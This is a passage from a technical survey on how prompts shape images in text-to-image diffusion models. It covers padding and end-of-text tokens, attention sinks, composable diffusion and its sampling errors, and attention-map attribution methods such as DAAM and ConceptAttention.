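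Stable Diffusion 1.5 also fills the unused positions of its 77-token input with more end-of-text markers, so a short prompt contains many more markers than words. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and combined the word vectors of one with the end-of-text vectors of the other. A question-answering model rated how well each image fitted the two prompts. The average was 0.44 for the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors and 0.33 for the one that supplied the word vectors. The object tended to come from the end-of-text vectors, though some colors and textures came from the word vectors.

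In another test, Yi and colleagues replaced either the word vectors or the end-of-text vectors with zeros. The score was 0.90 with both groups intact, 0.75 without the word vectors and 0.54 without the end-of-text vectors. The leave-one-out effects are therefore 0.15 for the word vectors and 0.36 for the end-of-text vectors. If we treat each group as a single token, their interaction is negative unless images made with neither group would score above 0.39. The two groups carry much of the same content, so removing only one understates how much the image depends on it.

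Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reached a partly opposite conclusion by masking chosen vectors in Stable Diffusion and then generating images. Masking any single vector left the overall content intact, except for the start marker, which has no meaning but which the network needs. Masking the word vectors changed the image far more than masking the same number of padding vectors. They concluded that word vectors carry the content and padding vectors carry the style.

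Part of the disagreement comes from how many vectors each group changed. Yi and colleagues swapped all the end-of-text vectors at once, and the effect weakened when they repeated the prompt's words to leave room for fewer end-of-text vectors. The first few of these vectors also had more effect than the later ones. Yi and colleagues measured thousands of images, while Yu and colleagues argued from examples, so the claim that padding carries only style has weaker support.

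Both papers studied CLIP encoders, and their findings do not carry over directly to later systems. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, compared six models on 500 prompts with ten seeds each. In four of them, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text encoder had stayed frozen while the image network trained. The padding vectors that came out of these encoders held almost nothing about the prompt. (Toker and colleagues treat CLIP's end-of-text marker as a special case, so this does not contradict Yi and colleagues.)

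In the other two models, whose encoders learned during image training, the padding did carry content. One of them connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net. Its padding vectors alone produced images closer to the normal ones (a distance of 0.48, where lower means more alike) than its word vectors alone did (7.37). Most of the content was in the padding nearest the words.

The end-of-text vector can also matter with T5. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small image models from scratch. Masking the end-of-text vector ruined the images on every measure when the encoder was T5, but did no harm when it was CLIP. The vector's importance thus depends on both the encoder and what the image network learned to take from the vector.

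### Competition in the softmax

When an image position attends to the tokens, token i gets the weight w_i and the position receives the output o:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here s_i is the score for how well the token's key matches the position's query, and u_i is the token's value vector. The output is a sum with one term per token, but the weights must sum to 1, so changing one token's score changes the other tokens' weights too. In the earlier example, "hat" had a weight of 0.5, "monkey" 0.3 and the other tokens 0.2 in total. If the score for "hat" rises by 1, its weight rises to 0.73 and the weight of "monkey" falls to 0.16, although the score and value vector for "monkey" are the same as before.

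Removing a token has the opposite effect, because the remaining weights grow until they sum to 1 again. The output then changes by

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(o - u_i)$$

This change depends on o, and therefore on all the other tokens. Setting the token's value vector to zero leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts exactly w_i u_i from the output, so within one layer the effects of zeroing two tokens add up. Replacing the token with a padding vector differs from both, because the padding gets its own weight. In the literature, "masking" can mean more than one of these operations, and they can give different results for the same word.

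Words compete less when one position, called an attention sink, takes most of the weight regardless of the prompt. Yi and colleagues found that the start marker in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an average weight above 0.9, even though the causal mask prevents it from containing any information about the prompt. The usual explanation is that the weights must sum to 1, so some token must receive weight even when none is relevant to an image position.

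Suppose we add a start marker with a weight of 0.92 to the example above, leaving 0.04 for "hat" and 0.024 for "monkey". Raising the score for "hat" by 1 now increases its weight to about 0.10 but lowers the weight of "monkey" by only 6%, compared with 46% before. Nearly all of the extra weight comes from the start marker.

Yi and colleagues also swapped only the keys of the end-of-text vectors, which affect the weights. The images still followed the prompt that supplied the words, by 0.71 to 0.24. So little weight falls outside the start marker that changing the other keys could have little effect. Swapping only the values gave a near tie of 0.37 to 0.40.

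In joint attention the softmax covers text and image positions together, so the attention weight on a word also depends on the image positions. Li and colleagues looked for sinks in two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and in Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model that builds an image from coarse to fine. The first position was almost never a sink in the diffusion models. In FLUX.1, the sinks tended to be at certain text positions, at the boundary between text and image, and in one corner of the image. The last of the 512 text positions, which holds padding when the prompt is short, is often a sink.

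Removing three frequent sink positions from FLUX.1 throughout denoising had little effect. The score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colors and positions, fell from 67.1 to 64.8, while the score on DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, rose slightly. In Infinity-2B, removing the first image token from the start lowered the GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4, but removing it only from the fourth scale onwards lowered the score only to 62.9. A position that receives a lot of attention may therefore be essential or nearly dispensable, so attention maps can mislead when read as attributions.

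### Token vectors that change with the image

In models that use cross-attention, the token vectors stop mixing after the text encoder, but in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 the joint attention layers keep changing them. Toker and colleagues studied this in FLUX, where the padding tokens carry almost no information when they leave the encoder. They ran a normal prompt and an all-padding prompt in parallel and copied vectors from the second run into the first before every attention block, at every denoising step.

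With the words replaced in this way, only the prompt's padding positions could carry content. The resulting images had a similarity of 0.72 to the normal images. The similarity was 0.46 when every position held blank padding, and 0.91 when the words stayed and only the padding was blank. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cozy style but did not fit the prompt well. FLUX had stored some of the prompt's visual content in the padding positions.

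Something similar may happen to other tokens that the user did not write. Systems that use a language model as the encoder often wrap the prompt in a fixed template. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper which found that template tokens act as "implicit semantic registers", places where the network stores information about the prompt.

These updates depend on the noisy image, so a token's vector deep in the network differs between seeds, and a score for it applies to only one image.

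Joint attention also makes masking harder. If an experimenter replaces the vector for "hat" with padding once, at the encoder's output, the first joint attention layer can write information from the other tokens and the image into that position. This isn't a problem for Kaplan and colleagues, who wanted to know what the vectors they kept could produce. Keeping the position blank requires replacing its vector again at every layer and step, as Toker and colleagues did.

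### How early steps shape later ones

Diffusion models settle the layout of an image before its details. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the way noise destroys fine texture early and large shapes only late, so the reverse process recovers the shapes first. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt also has most of its effect during those first steps. When Yi and colleagues removed the text from the last 20 of 50 steps, the images had a similarity of 0.996 to the originals. The similarity was 0.84 without text in the last 40 steps and 0.54 with no text at all.

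The cut-off varies between models. In PixArt-Alpha, which has a T5 encoder, removing the text from the last 20 of 50 steps lowered the similarity to 0.94, and removing it from the last 30 lowered it to 0.74. With a different sampler that takes 25 steps, removing the text from the last 15 lowered the similarity only to 0.91. A claim that a word acts "early" should therefore specify both the model and the sampler.

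If two words act at different steps, the later one acts on an image that the earlier one has already changed. Wang and colleagues show how this can work in small models. Each prompt describes two colored shapes and one of eight spatial relations, as in "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one version of the model, each token has a fixed random vector plus a code for its position, so tokens cannot mix before they reach the image network.

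Once trained, this version builds the image in two stages. One attention head responds to the relation words from the first step, when the image is still pure noise. For "above", it gives more weight to positions nearer the top, which marks where the first object should go. A second head, mostly active between steps 4 and 8 of 14, connects the marked positions to the shape word, so that shape forms there. Blocking the first head's access to the relation words cut layout accuracy from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's access to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%.

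Wang and colleagues also fed the first head's output directly to the second head. The second head then attended to "square" from the marked positions, but showed no clear pattern without the mark. The relation word therefore determines where in the image the word "square" has its effect. The two words interact strongly if we measure the effect at a single image position, but they may hardly interact if we measure whether a square appears anywhere.

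### Masking a vector and deleting a word

The same task with a T5 encoder gave a different result. Wang and colleagues found that masking the relation word's vector had little effect on the layout, while masking the second shape word's vector lowered the accuracy for shapes, color binding and layout by 50%. That drop is weak evidence on its own, because a program can hardly check the relation between two shapes if one of them is wrong. Editing the vector gave better evidence. When they subtracted the direction for "lower left" from the second shape's vector and added a scaled-up direction for "lower right", the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colors. T5 had copied the relation into the second shape's vector, and the image network used it from there.

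Suppose someone wants to know how much the relation word contributes to the layout. Masking its vector suggests almost nothing. If the word is deleted before encoding, though, the prompt no longer mentions a relation, and the layout can be right only by chance, about one time in eight. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Write h for the vectors of the full prompt, h_mask for the same vectors with one word's vector masked, and h_del for the vectors that the encoder produces after the word is deleted. The effect of deletion then splits into two parts:

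$$v(h) - v(h_{\text{del}}) = \big[v(h) - v(h_{\text{mask}})\big] + \big[v(h_{\text{mask}}) - v(h_{\text{del}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the vector at the word's own position. The second is the word's effect on all the other vectors, plus side effects of deletion such as shifted positions and broken grammar. With invented accuracies of 0.81 for the full prompt, 0.79 with the vector masked and 0.125 with the word deleted, the word's own vector accounts for 0.02 of the effect and the second bracket for 0.665. If the two changes interact, changing the other vectors first and masking the word's own vector second would give a different split.

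Yu and colleagues give an example from Stable Diffusion. Changing the prompt from "a photo of a dog" to "a photo of a cat" altered the whole picture, while swapping only that word's vector replaced the dog and kept the background. They present this as an editing technique and report no numbers for it, but it fits the formula because the end-of-text and padding vectors still came from the dog prompt.

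Deletion can also make an unimportant word look important. The small T5 models were trained on captions that never put an article directly before a shape or its color. Adding "the" before the second object cut the largest model's layout accuracy from 0.81 to 0.50, although the shapes and colors stayed about as accurate. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to the second shape's vector, which "the" shifted towards some spatial relations and away from others. In a leave-one-out test on the longer prompt, deleting "the" would therefore improve layout accuracy by 0.31, far more than masking the relation word would change it. The version with random vectors kept an accuracy of about 0.85 with the added word.

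To test how close the T5 vector comes to a simple sum, they also modeled the second shape's vector as the sum of four fixed vectors, one each for its shape, its color, the other shape and the relation. This sum explained 73% of the variance in the T5 vectors, but only 53% after the image network's first processing of them. The unexplained variance includes differences in wording as well as interactions.

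A model trained on images of two shapes on a gray background may not store relations the way a large model does. Wang and colleagues repeated the masking test on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model, with the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human". In this model, the relation word's own vector held most of the spatial information, and the nouns held some. This result comes from one prompt, on a model that handled only 8 of 30 object pairs reasonably well, but it is enough to show that the small models' result is not a general rule and that the gap between masking and deletion has to be measured for each model.

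## Adding up one noise prediction per concept

One way to stop words from mixing in the text encoder is to give each concept its own prompt and combine only the outputs of the image network. At a step with latent z, the contribution of concept i is then the difference that its prompt c_i makes to the noise prediction:

$$d_i(z) = \epsilon_\theta(z, c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(z, \varnothing)$$

Adding these differences to the prediction for the empty prompt, which serves as the baseline, gives one prediction for all the concepts together. This prediction is an array of numbers rather than a single value. It is additive by construction, but that does not yet show that it is the right prediction for the full prompt.

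### The formula and its assumption

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived the sum from Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be the probability density of images without a prompt. The density of images that fit n concepts is

$$p(x \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid x) \;=\; p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(c_i \mid x)$$

The equality holds only if the concepts are independent given the image. Bayes' rule also says that p(c_i | x) is proportional to p(x | c_i)/p(x), so

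$$p(x \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \;\propto\; p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{p(x)}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the unknown constant. The gradient of a log-density is known as its score. A diffusion model's noise prediction approximates the score of the noisy images, multiplied by −σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Putting noise predictions in place of scores gives composable diffusion:

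$$\hat\epsilon(z) = \epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i(z)$$

In the derivation, every weight w_i equals 1, but users can raise a weight to strengthen its concept. With a single concept, the combined prediction is the same as in the guidance formula.

Liu and colleagues combined short phrases rather than single words. Using OpenAI's model GLIDE, they replaced one long sentence with the phrases "A pink sky in the horizon", "A sailboat at the sea" and "Overwater bungalows". The image made from the combined phrases included the bungalows, which GLIDE had left out when given the full sentence.

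Liu and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects. The network had learned to place one object at a given position, and a classifier checked whether all the requested positions were filled. Accuracy was 86.4% for one position, 59.2% for two and 31.4% for three. The best competing method reached only 7.3% for three. If each position had succeeded or failed independently, accuracy would have been about 75% for two and 65% for three, so the combined concepts interfered with each other. Accuracy was lower for relations such as "to the left of", at 60.4% for one and 2.8% for three.

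### Why "baseball" and "bat" break the assumption

Two words are independent given the image if, once someone has seen the picture, learning that its caption contains one word doesn't change how likely it is to contain the other. The assumption holds automatically for properties that the image fully determines, such as whether there is a cube in the lower left corner. It need not hold for the words in a caption, because people choose them together.

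Suppose 40% of people would caption a certain photograph "baseball bat" and the other 60% "wooden club". The words "baseball" and "bat" then each have a probability of 0.40, and so does the pair. If the words were independent, the pair would have a probability of 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. A second photograph shows a bat, the animal, flying over a ballpark. For this one, people mention "baseball" and "bat" independently, each 40% of the time, so the pair does have a probability of 0.16. If both photographs are equally common, the first should be 2.5 times as likely as the second for a prompt with both words. The formula makes them equally likely because it assumes the words are independent in both cases.

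Multiplying densities still resolves some ambiguity. Images of the animal are rare among baseball pictures, so the density for "baseball" assigns them low probability, and the combined formula may well produce the right kind of bat. But the formula cannot represent that the two words together name one thing.

The same reasoning gives an expression for the interaction at a single step. If all the noise predictions were exact, it would be

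$$\epsilon(z,\{c_1,c_2\}) - \epsilon(z,c_1) - \epsilon(z,c_2) + \epsilon(z,\varnothing) = -\sigma\,\nabla_z \log \frac{p(c_1,c_2 \mid z)}{p(c_1 \mid z)\,p(c_2 \mid z)}$$

The interaction is zero everywhere only if the ratio on the right is the same for every z. In the caption example, the ratio is 2.5 for one photograph and 1 for the other.

In some of Liu and colleagues' failed examples, two concepts seem to have shaped the same object. Combining a bird with a flower produced a bird shape in the colors of a flower, and combining a dog with a sofa produced a sofa with fur. These failures usually occurred when both objects belonged in the center of the image. Liu and colleagues attribute a different failure, a red bear generated from the input "a bear in a red forest", to the pretrained model itself, which confuses attributes.

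### Noise creates a second error

Even when two concepts are independent given the finished image, their noise predictions can fail to add up during generation, because the network's input is a noisy latent z that could have come from many clean images x. The probability of both concepts given z is the average of p(c₁ | x)p(c₂ | x) over those images, which generally differs from p(c₁ | z)p(c₂ | z), the product of the two separate averages.

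Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that sampling from a product of distributions requires the score of the product after noise is added to it. Composable diffusion instead adds noise to each distribution separately and sums the scores.

An example with one-number "images" shows the size of the error. Let two concepts have Gaussian densities of variance 1, centered at 0 and 2. Their product is a Gaussian centered at 1 with variance 0.5. Adding noise of variance s² raises that variance to 0.5 + s², so the true score is a straight line with slope

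$$-\frac{1}{0.5+s^2}$$

Adding the noise to each Gaussian first gives two scores with slope −1/(1 + s²), whose sum has slope

$$-\frac{2}{1+s^2}$$

Both slopes are −2 when s² = 0. When s² = 1, the correct slope is −0.67 and the summed score's slope is −1, so the summed score pulls towards the center 1.5 times as strongly as it should. This ratio approaches 2 as the noise increases.

Composable diffusion also divides by the unprompted density, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If that density is a broad Gaussian centered at 1 with variance 10, the slope at s² = 1 is −0.66 for the true score and −0.91 for the summed score. A deterministic sampler that starts from noise of variance 100 and follows the summed score down to zero noise produces samples with the right center but too little variety. Their standard deviation is about 0.33, while the true value is 0.73.

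Averaging the scores instead of summing them works for two Gaussians of equal variance, although the result is their geometric mean, not their product. But in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that for Gaussians with the same center but different variances, averaging gives the wrong score at every noise level above zero. They point out that ordinary guidance has the same flaw, so even for a single concept it only approximates the distribution its formula suggests.

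### Correcting the sampler

Du and colleagues keep the summed score but change how the sampler uses it. At each noise level, the sum is the correct score of some distribution, but not of the one an ordinary sampler requires. In the example with two Gaussians, the sum at s² = 1 is the score of a Gaussian with variance 1, while the noised product has variance 1.5. Both variances reach 0.5 as the noise falls to zero.

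The corrected sampler therefore takes several small steps at each noise level before moving to the next. In the simplest version, each step moves the latent a little along the score and adds fresh noise, so that the samples converge to the distribution that has the summed score. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). More accurate versions compare the density before and after each step and reject some steps. They need an energy-based model, which is a network that provides the log-density up to a constant. An ordinary noise predictor does not provide this.

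On two-dimensional test data with an ordinary noise predictor, the average log-likelihood of samples under the true product was −6.47 for the ordinary sampler and 2.40 for the best corrected sampler. Running the ordinary sampler for as many steps as the corrected one raised its average only to −2.92, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

The CLEVR results are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues again trained networks on the position of one object and combined up to five positions:

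| Network | Sampler | Accuracy, one position | Accuracy, five positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise predictor | ordinary | 70.8% | 57.4% |
| Noise predictor | best corrected | 79.1% | 62.3% |
| Energy-based | ordinary | 71.0% | 51.0% |
| Energy-based | best corrected | 91.6% | 72.7% |

With one position, the unprompted predictions cancel, so there is nothing to combine. The corrected sampler still improved the energy-based network by 20.6 points for one position, compared with 21.7 points for five. For the noise predictor, the gain was larger for one position than for five. Most of the improvement on CLEVR therefore seems to come from better sampling in general rather than from correcting errors caused by adding predictions. The two-dimensional results are stronger evidence for Du and colleagues' conclusion that the sampler is the problem, because the true product is known in that case.

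The corrected samplers can take five times as long as ordinary sampling, and the energy-based network doubles the memory and computation. The method also fails when the distributions do not overlap. For text prompts, Du and colleagues show example images but give no accuracy figures.

In *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) later made a similar rejection step possible with ordinary noise predictors. They estimate the change in log-density by adding up the score along a path from the current latent to the proposed one. A learned noise prediction is not exactly the gradient of any function, so the estimate depends somewhat on the path. They report relative improvements similar in size to those of energy-based models, without training a new network.

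### When the sum is exactly right

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, first define what counts as successfully combining concepts. Each concept is assigned an aspect of the image that it should control, such as the pixels around one position. A combined distribution is a projective composition if each aspect has the same distribution as in the images of its concept alone. The combined images may be of a kind that none of the separate distributions contains.

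The main theorem on projective composition requires a background distribution and a division of the pixels into non-overlapping sets. Each concept may change only its own set, leaving all other pixels distributed as in the background. The sets must also be statistically independent. Under these conditions, adding the score differences to the background's score gives a projective composition, and the ordinary sampler draws from it correctly.

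Adding the differences still works with noise because the noise affects each pixel separately. Within the first concept's pixels, the second concept's score equals the background's at every noise level, so their difference is zero and the sum is exactly the first concept's score. The two Gaussians above break the condition because both concepts act on the same number. "Baseball" and "bat" also break it, since both help determine the same object.

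In this theory, the background is the baseline, and using the unprompted prediction for it, as is usual, can fail badly. Bradley and colleagues trained networks on scenes with exactly one object, then tried to combine positions. This worked for several objects when the background was an empty scene. It failed, often producing no objects at all, when the background was the unprompted distribution, which has a single object in a random place. The formula can explain this failure because it multiplies the densities of the separate concepts, and each density is zero for any image with two objects.

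Unprompted predictions worked better when the training scenes contained one to five objects. A random scene of that kind acts roughly like a background of independent clutter. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this is why composable diffusion often succeeds with text-to-image models, whose training images also contain many things.

Few concepts correspond to a fixed set of pixels. "Oil painting", for example, affects every pixel. A second theorem covers such cases. If some smooth, invertible transformation turns the image into features that meet the conditions, the product of densities is still correct for finished images, even if the transformation is unknown. But the ordinary sampler is guaranteed to reach that product only if the transformation is a rotation or reflection.

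Combining colors is one way to test that limit. In scenes with a gray background, yellow objects differ from the background mainly in the blue channel. Yellow combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta, whose blue channel is similar to the background's, but not with red, green, brown or gray. More sophisticated samplers also failed on the incompatible colors, so correcting the sampler does not always fix the problem.

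In SDXL, combining "photo of a dog" with "photo, with red hat" gave the expected picture, while combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" did not. These are single examples, and Bradley and colleagues do not claim that real prompts satisfy their conditions exactly. Their theory suggests that adding is more likely to work for concepts that control different places in the image, or for a subject and a style, than for two objects that would occupy the same place.

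### One joint prediction or a sum of separate ones

*OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of generating images of handwritten digits placed side by side. The joint method gives the network both digits at once, while the decomposed method adds one difference per digit. The gap between the two predictions is the single-step interaction from above, multiplied by the guidance weight. The networks were trained on a limited set of digit pairs and then tested on eight pairs that had not occurred in training.

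The decomposed method reduced errors from 323 to 171 with a diffusion model and from 158 to 99 with flow matching, the straight-path training that Stable Diffusion 3 also uses. If each pair had 300 test images, which roughly fits the accuracies given elsewhere in the paper, the error rates fell from about 13% to 7% and from about 7% to 4%. In this experiment, the interaction that the network had learned was mostly a mistake, which arose because those pairs were missing from its training data. However, the task favors adding because the left and right digits occupy separate halves of the image, much as the theorem about separate pixels requires, whereas the meaning of "baseball bat" depends on the interaction between the words.

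Doan and colleagues also used the sum for only part of the sampling run. With the diffusion model, using it in the first 15% of the steps raised accuracy by 5.3 points from 87.2%. With flow matching, it worked best between 10% and 25% of the way through, and the gain was at most 1.1 points. They describe the two predictions as nearly identical at the very start, when the latent is mostly noise. That fits the flow-matching result but is hard to reconcile with the diffusion result, where the first steps mattered most. They have not tested large text-to-image models.

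In *CMAD*, Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2026) question whether a product of densities is the right target. They see no reason why any fixed formula should define how to combine realism with fidelity to a prompt, so they instead train several diffusion models to cooperate towards a stated goal. In their test, two or three models each drew one horizontal stripe of a digit, and a classifier recognized the intended digit in at least 97.8% of the images. This shows that learned cooperation can work, but the test didn't compare joint and separate text prompts.

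### What a single-step difference can tell

The difference d_i(z) measures how the prediction for this latent, at this noise level, changes when the concept's prompt replaces the empty one. It is an array with the same shape as the latent, so it also shows where the change occurs. The difference alone does not show whether the change helps to explain the image.

Yu and Gao (2025), in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, add that missing comparison. They take a finished image, mix in known noise ε, and check whether the concept's prompt helps the network to predict that noise:

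$$\text{lift}(x \mid c_i) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z,c_i)\|^2\,\Big]$$

The average runs over noise levels and noise samples and approximates log p(x | c_i)/p(x), a quantity that information measures also use. Expanding the squares turns the expression inside the average into 2(ε − ε_θ(z,∅))·d_i − ‖d_i‖², so a large difference raises the concept's score only if it points towards the true noise. Suppose the unprompted prediction for one cell is 0.20 and the prompted one is 0.30. If the true noise is 0.28, the prompted prediction is closer and the cell's score is +0.006. If the true noise is 0.22, the same difference of 0.10 gives −0.006.

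Yu and Gao use the score to accept or reject images. When a prompt requires several objects, each one must pass, so a high score for one cannot make up for another being absent. In text-to-image models, they compute the score for each cell of the latent and count an object as present if the score is positive in more than 250 cells, a threshold they took from the median count across their images. They report better agreement with prompts in two-dimensional tests, on CLEVR, and in text-to-image generation. With composable diffusion, the check can reuse predictions made during generation.

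The score measures whether the concept fits the image, not whether the word caused the concept to appear. If a seed produces a monkey in a hat even without "hat" in the prompt, the score for "hat" can still be positive.

It is tempting to add up the differences from all the steps and call the total the word's contribution to the picture. The trouble is that each difference compares two predictions for the same latent, while two complete runs, with and without the concept, soon have different latents. Let z and z′ be those latents at some step. The gap between the two runs' predictions is

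$$\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z',\varnothing) = \big[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big] + \big[\epsilon(z,\varnothing) - \epsilon(z',\varnothing)\big]$$

The first bracket is the single-step difference. The second, which the sum of differences leaves out, is the network's response to changes made in earlier steps.

In a simple example, the latent is one number that starts at 0, and each step subtracts the prediction. The prediction is 0.5z without the concept and 0.5(z − 1) with it, so the difference is −0.5 at every step. Subtracting this difference three times gives a total change of 1.5. But the latent goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 with the concept, and stays at 0 without it. Each step halves the effect of the earlier ones, so the three steps contribute 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 to the final value. A real network can also amplify an early change, as when a faint outline determines which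 object appears.

A better prediction at each step also doesn't guarantee a better image. Razafindralambo and colleagues averaged the noise predictions of five separately trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The average prediction error fell slightly, from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but the FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, worsened from 4.79 for a typical single model to 4.98.

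Step contributions will sum to the change in the finished image if they are measured by generating the image repeatedly from the same seed, keeping the concept's prompt for one more step each time. With 30 steps this takes 31 images, and the changes from each image to the next in any chosen measurement always add up to the total change. The contributions still depend on the order in which steps are added. Introducing the concept from the last step backwards can give different contributions, because the late steps then act on a latent that the concept has not yet shaped.

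## Attention maps as attribution

Composable diffusion needs a separate prediction for every concept, whereas attention weights require almost no extra computation because the model already computes them while making the image. They give each token a number between 0 and 1 at every image position, and these numbers form a heat map that can be laid over the image. A map for "hat" shows where image positions attend to the vector for "hat", but the weights alone do not determine how much the image would change without the word.

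### Building a heat map for one word

Tang and colleagues turned to attention partly because gradients would have required a backward pass through the network for every pixel at every denoising step. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), has four stages:

1. During generation, record the weight that each image position gives to the token. Do this at every step, in every cross-attention layer and in every head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer).
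2. Enlarge each array of weights to the size of the image by interpolation, because the deeper layers of the U-Net work on coarser grids.
3. Add up the enlarged arrays, pixel by pixel.
4. If a yes-or-no mask is needed, keep the pixels whose total is at least a fraction τ of the map's own maximum.

Written out, with F for an enlarged array, the map for token k is

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{\text{steps}}\ \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{heads}} F_k[x,y]$$

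The attention weights of all tokens sum to 1 at each position, so the maps of all tokens, including padding, sum to the same total at every pixel. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads. With 30 steps, the total is therefore 128 × 30 = 3,840 for any prompt and image. It would still be 3,840 if every value vector were zero and the words had no effect, so the maps divide up the attention rather than the change that the prompt makes to the image.

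The threshold also hides differences in strength. A comma with tiny weights everywhere can get as large a mask as "monkey", because the threshold depends on each word's own maximum. Tang and colleagues also rescale each picture, and they note that one comma's brightly colored map is weak in absolute terms.

### Outlines and ratings

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions with swapped nouns, then outlined the named objects by hand. They scored each mask by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the outline divided by the total area they cover. With τ = 0.4, the masks averaged 64.8% on the ordinary captions and 60.8% on the swapped ones across 80 common object types. This was a strong result in 2022 for a by-product of image generation. Marking the whole image as the object would have scored about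 20%, while Mask2Former, a network trained on outlined objects, scored 84.0% and 80.0%.

Many words don't refer to anything with an outline, so fifty people also rated how well the maps reflected 2,800 words from 14 parts of speech. On average, maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives came close to "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". Tang and colleagues excluded any word that at least one of its three raters found too abstract. This removed words like the "with" in "monkey with hat walking" and left only six parts of speech with enough ratings. The researchers also concede that different maps could suit the same word, and claim only that theirs are plausible.

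Park and colleagues later tested whether averaging only some of the attention heads works better than averaging all of them. For each head in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they checked which of 34 concepts most often drew the highest attention, then averaged only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. On 100 images of single animals, this raised the IoU from 75.4% with all heads to 77.7%, while the 30 least relevant heads scored 61.7%. The gain is fragile, since using 20 heads instead of 30 gave 70.0%, worse than using all of them, and the number 30 was chosen on the same benchmark.

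In their "mouse" example, a prompt about a mouse and other office objects produced both the animal and the computer device. For the word "mouse", the attention heads for animals highlighted only the animal, the heads for electronics highlighted only the device, and the map from all heads covered both. Summing over heads can therefore merge two meanings of one word.

### Maps that overlap

Stable Diffusion is less likely to draw both objects in a prompt when they are similar. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", about half of them with two objects from the same category. Both objects appeared in 52% of the same-category images and 61% of the others. The two nouns' attention maps had an average intersection over union of 46.7% in the same-category images and 22.9% in the rest. Both objects appeared in more than 70% of the images with little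 overlap between the maps, and in at most 36% of those with heavy overlap.

The overlap may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Once the image starts turning into a single animal, the positions on that animal match both nouns best, so the nouns' maps will coincide whatever made the other animal disappear.

Similar token vectors could also produce overlapping maps. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, study maps that highlight a dog when someone asks for "cat". Suppose the map V depends linearly on the text vector, and the vectors for words A and B have length 1 and an angle θ between them. Then

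$$V_B = \cos\theta \; V_A + V_{\text{rest}}$$

where V_rest comes from the part of B's vector that is perpendicular to A's. For the names of 1,000 standard object classes, the cosine averaged 0.59 over all pairs and was never zero. With a typical pair, the map for the absent object would contain more than half of the map for the present one. DAAM fits the assumption only roughly, because a softmax is not linear, so the equation does not predict how large the overlap will be. It does show that a convincing map is weak evidence that the model has drawn the thing named.

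### Concept vectors that leave the image alone

In FLUX.1 and other models with joint attention, each layer updates the prompt's vectors. To get a map for a word that isn't in the prompt, the user would have to add it, which would change the image. ConceptAttention, the method of Helbling and colleagues, avoids this with a second set of text vectors. The user lists one-token concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". T5 encodes them, and they pass through the same layers as the prompt, with the same learned weights. In each attention operation, the concept vectors take in information from the image positions and from one another. The image positions and the prompt tokens never attend to the concept vectors, so the concepts don't change the image.

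The maps do not come from the attention weights. Each attention operation produces an output vector o_x for image position x and o_c for concept c, and the map compares the two:

$$\phi(x,c) = \frac{e^{\,o_x \cdot o_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,o_x \cdot o_{c'}}}$$

For the benchmarks, Helbling and colleagues averaged this over ten layers of FLUX-schnell. They used photographs with known outlines, to which they added a medium amount of noise before passing them through the network. These are the IoU scores, in percent:

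| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw attention maps | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not reported |

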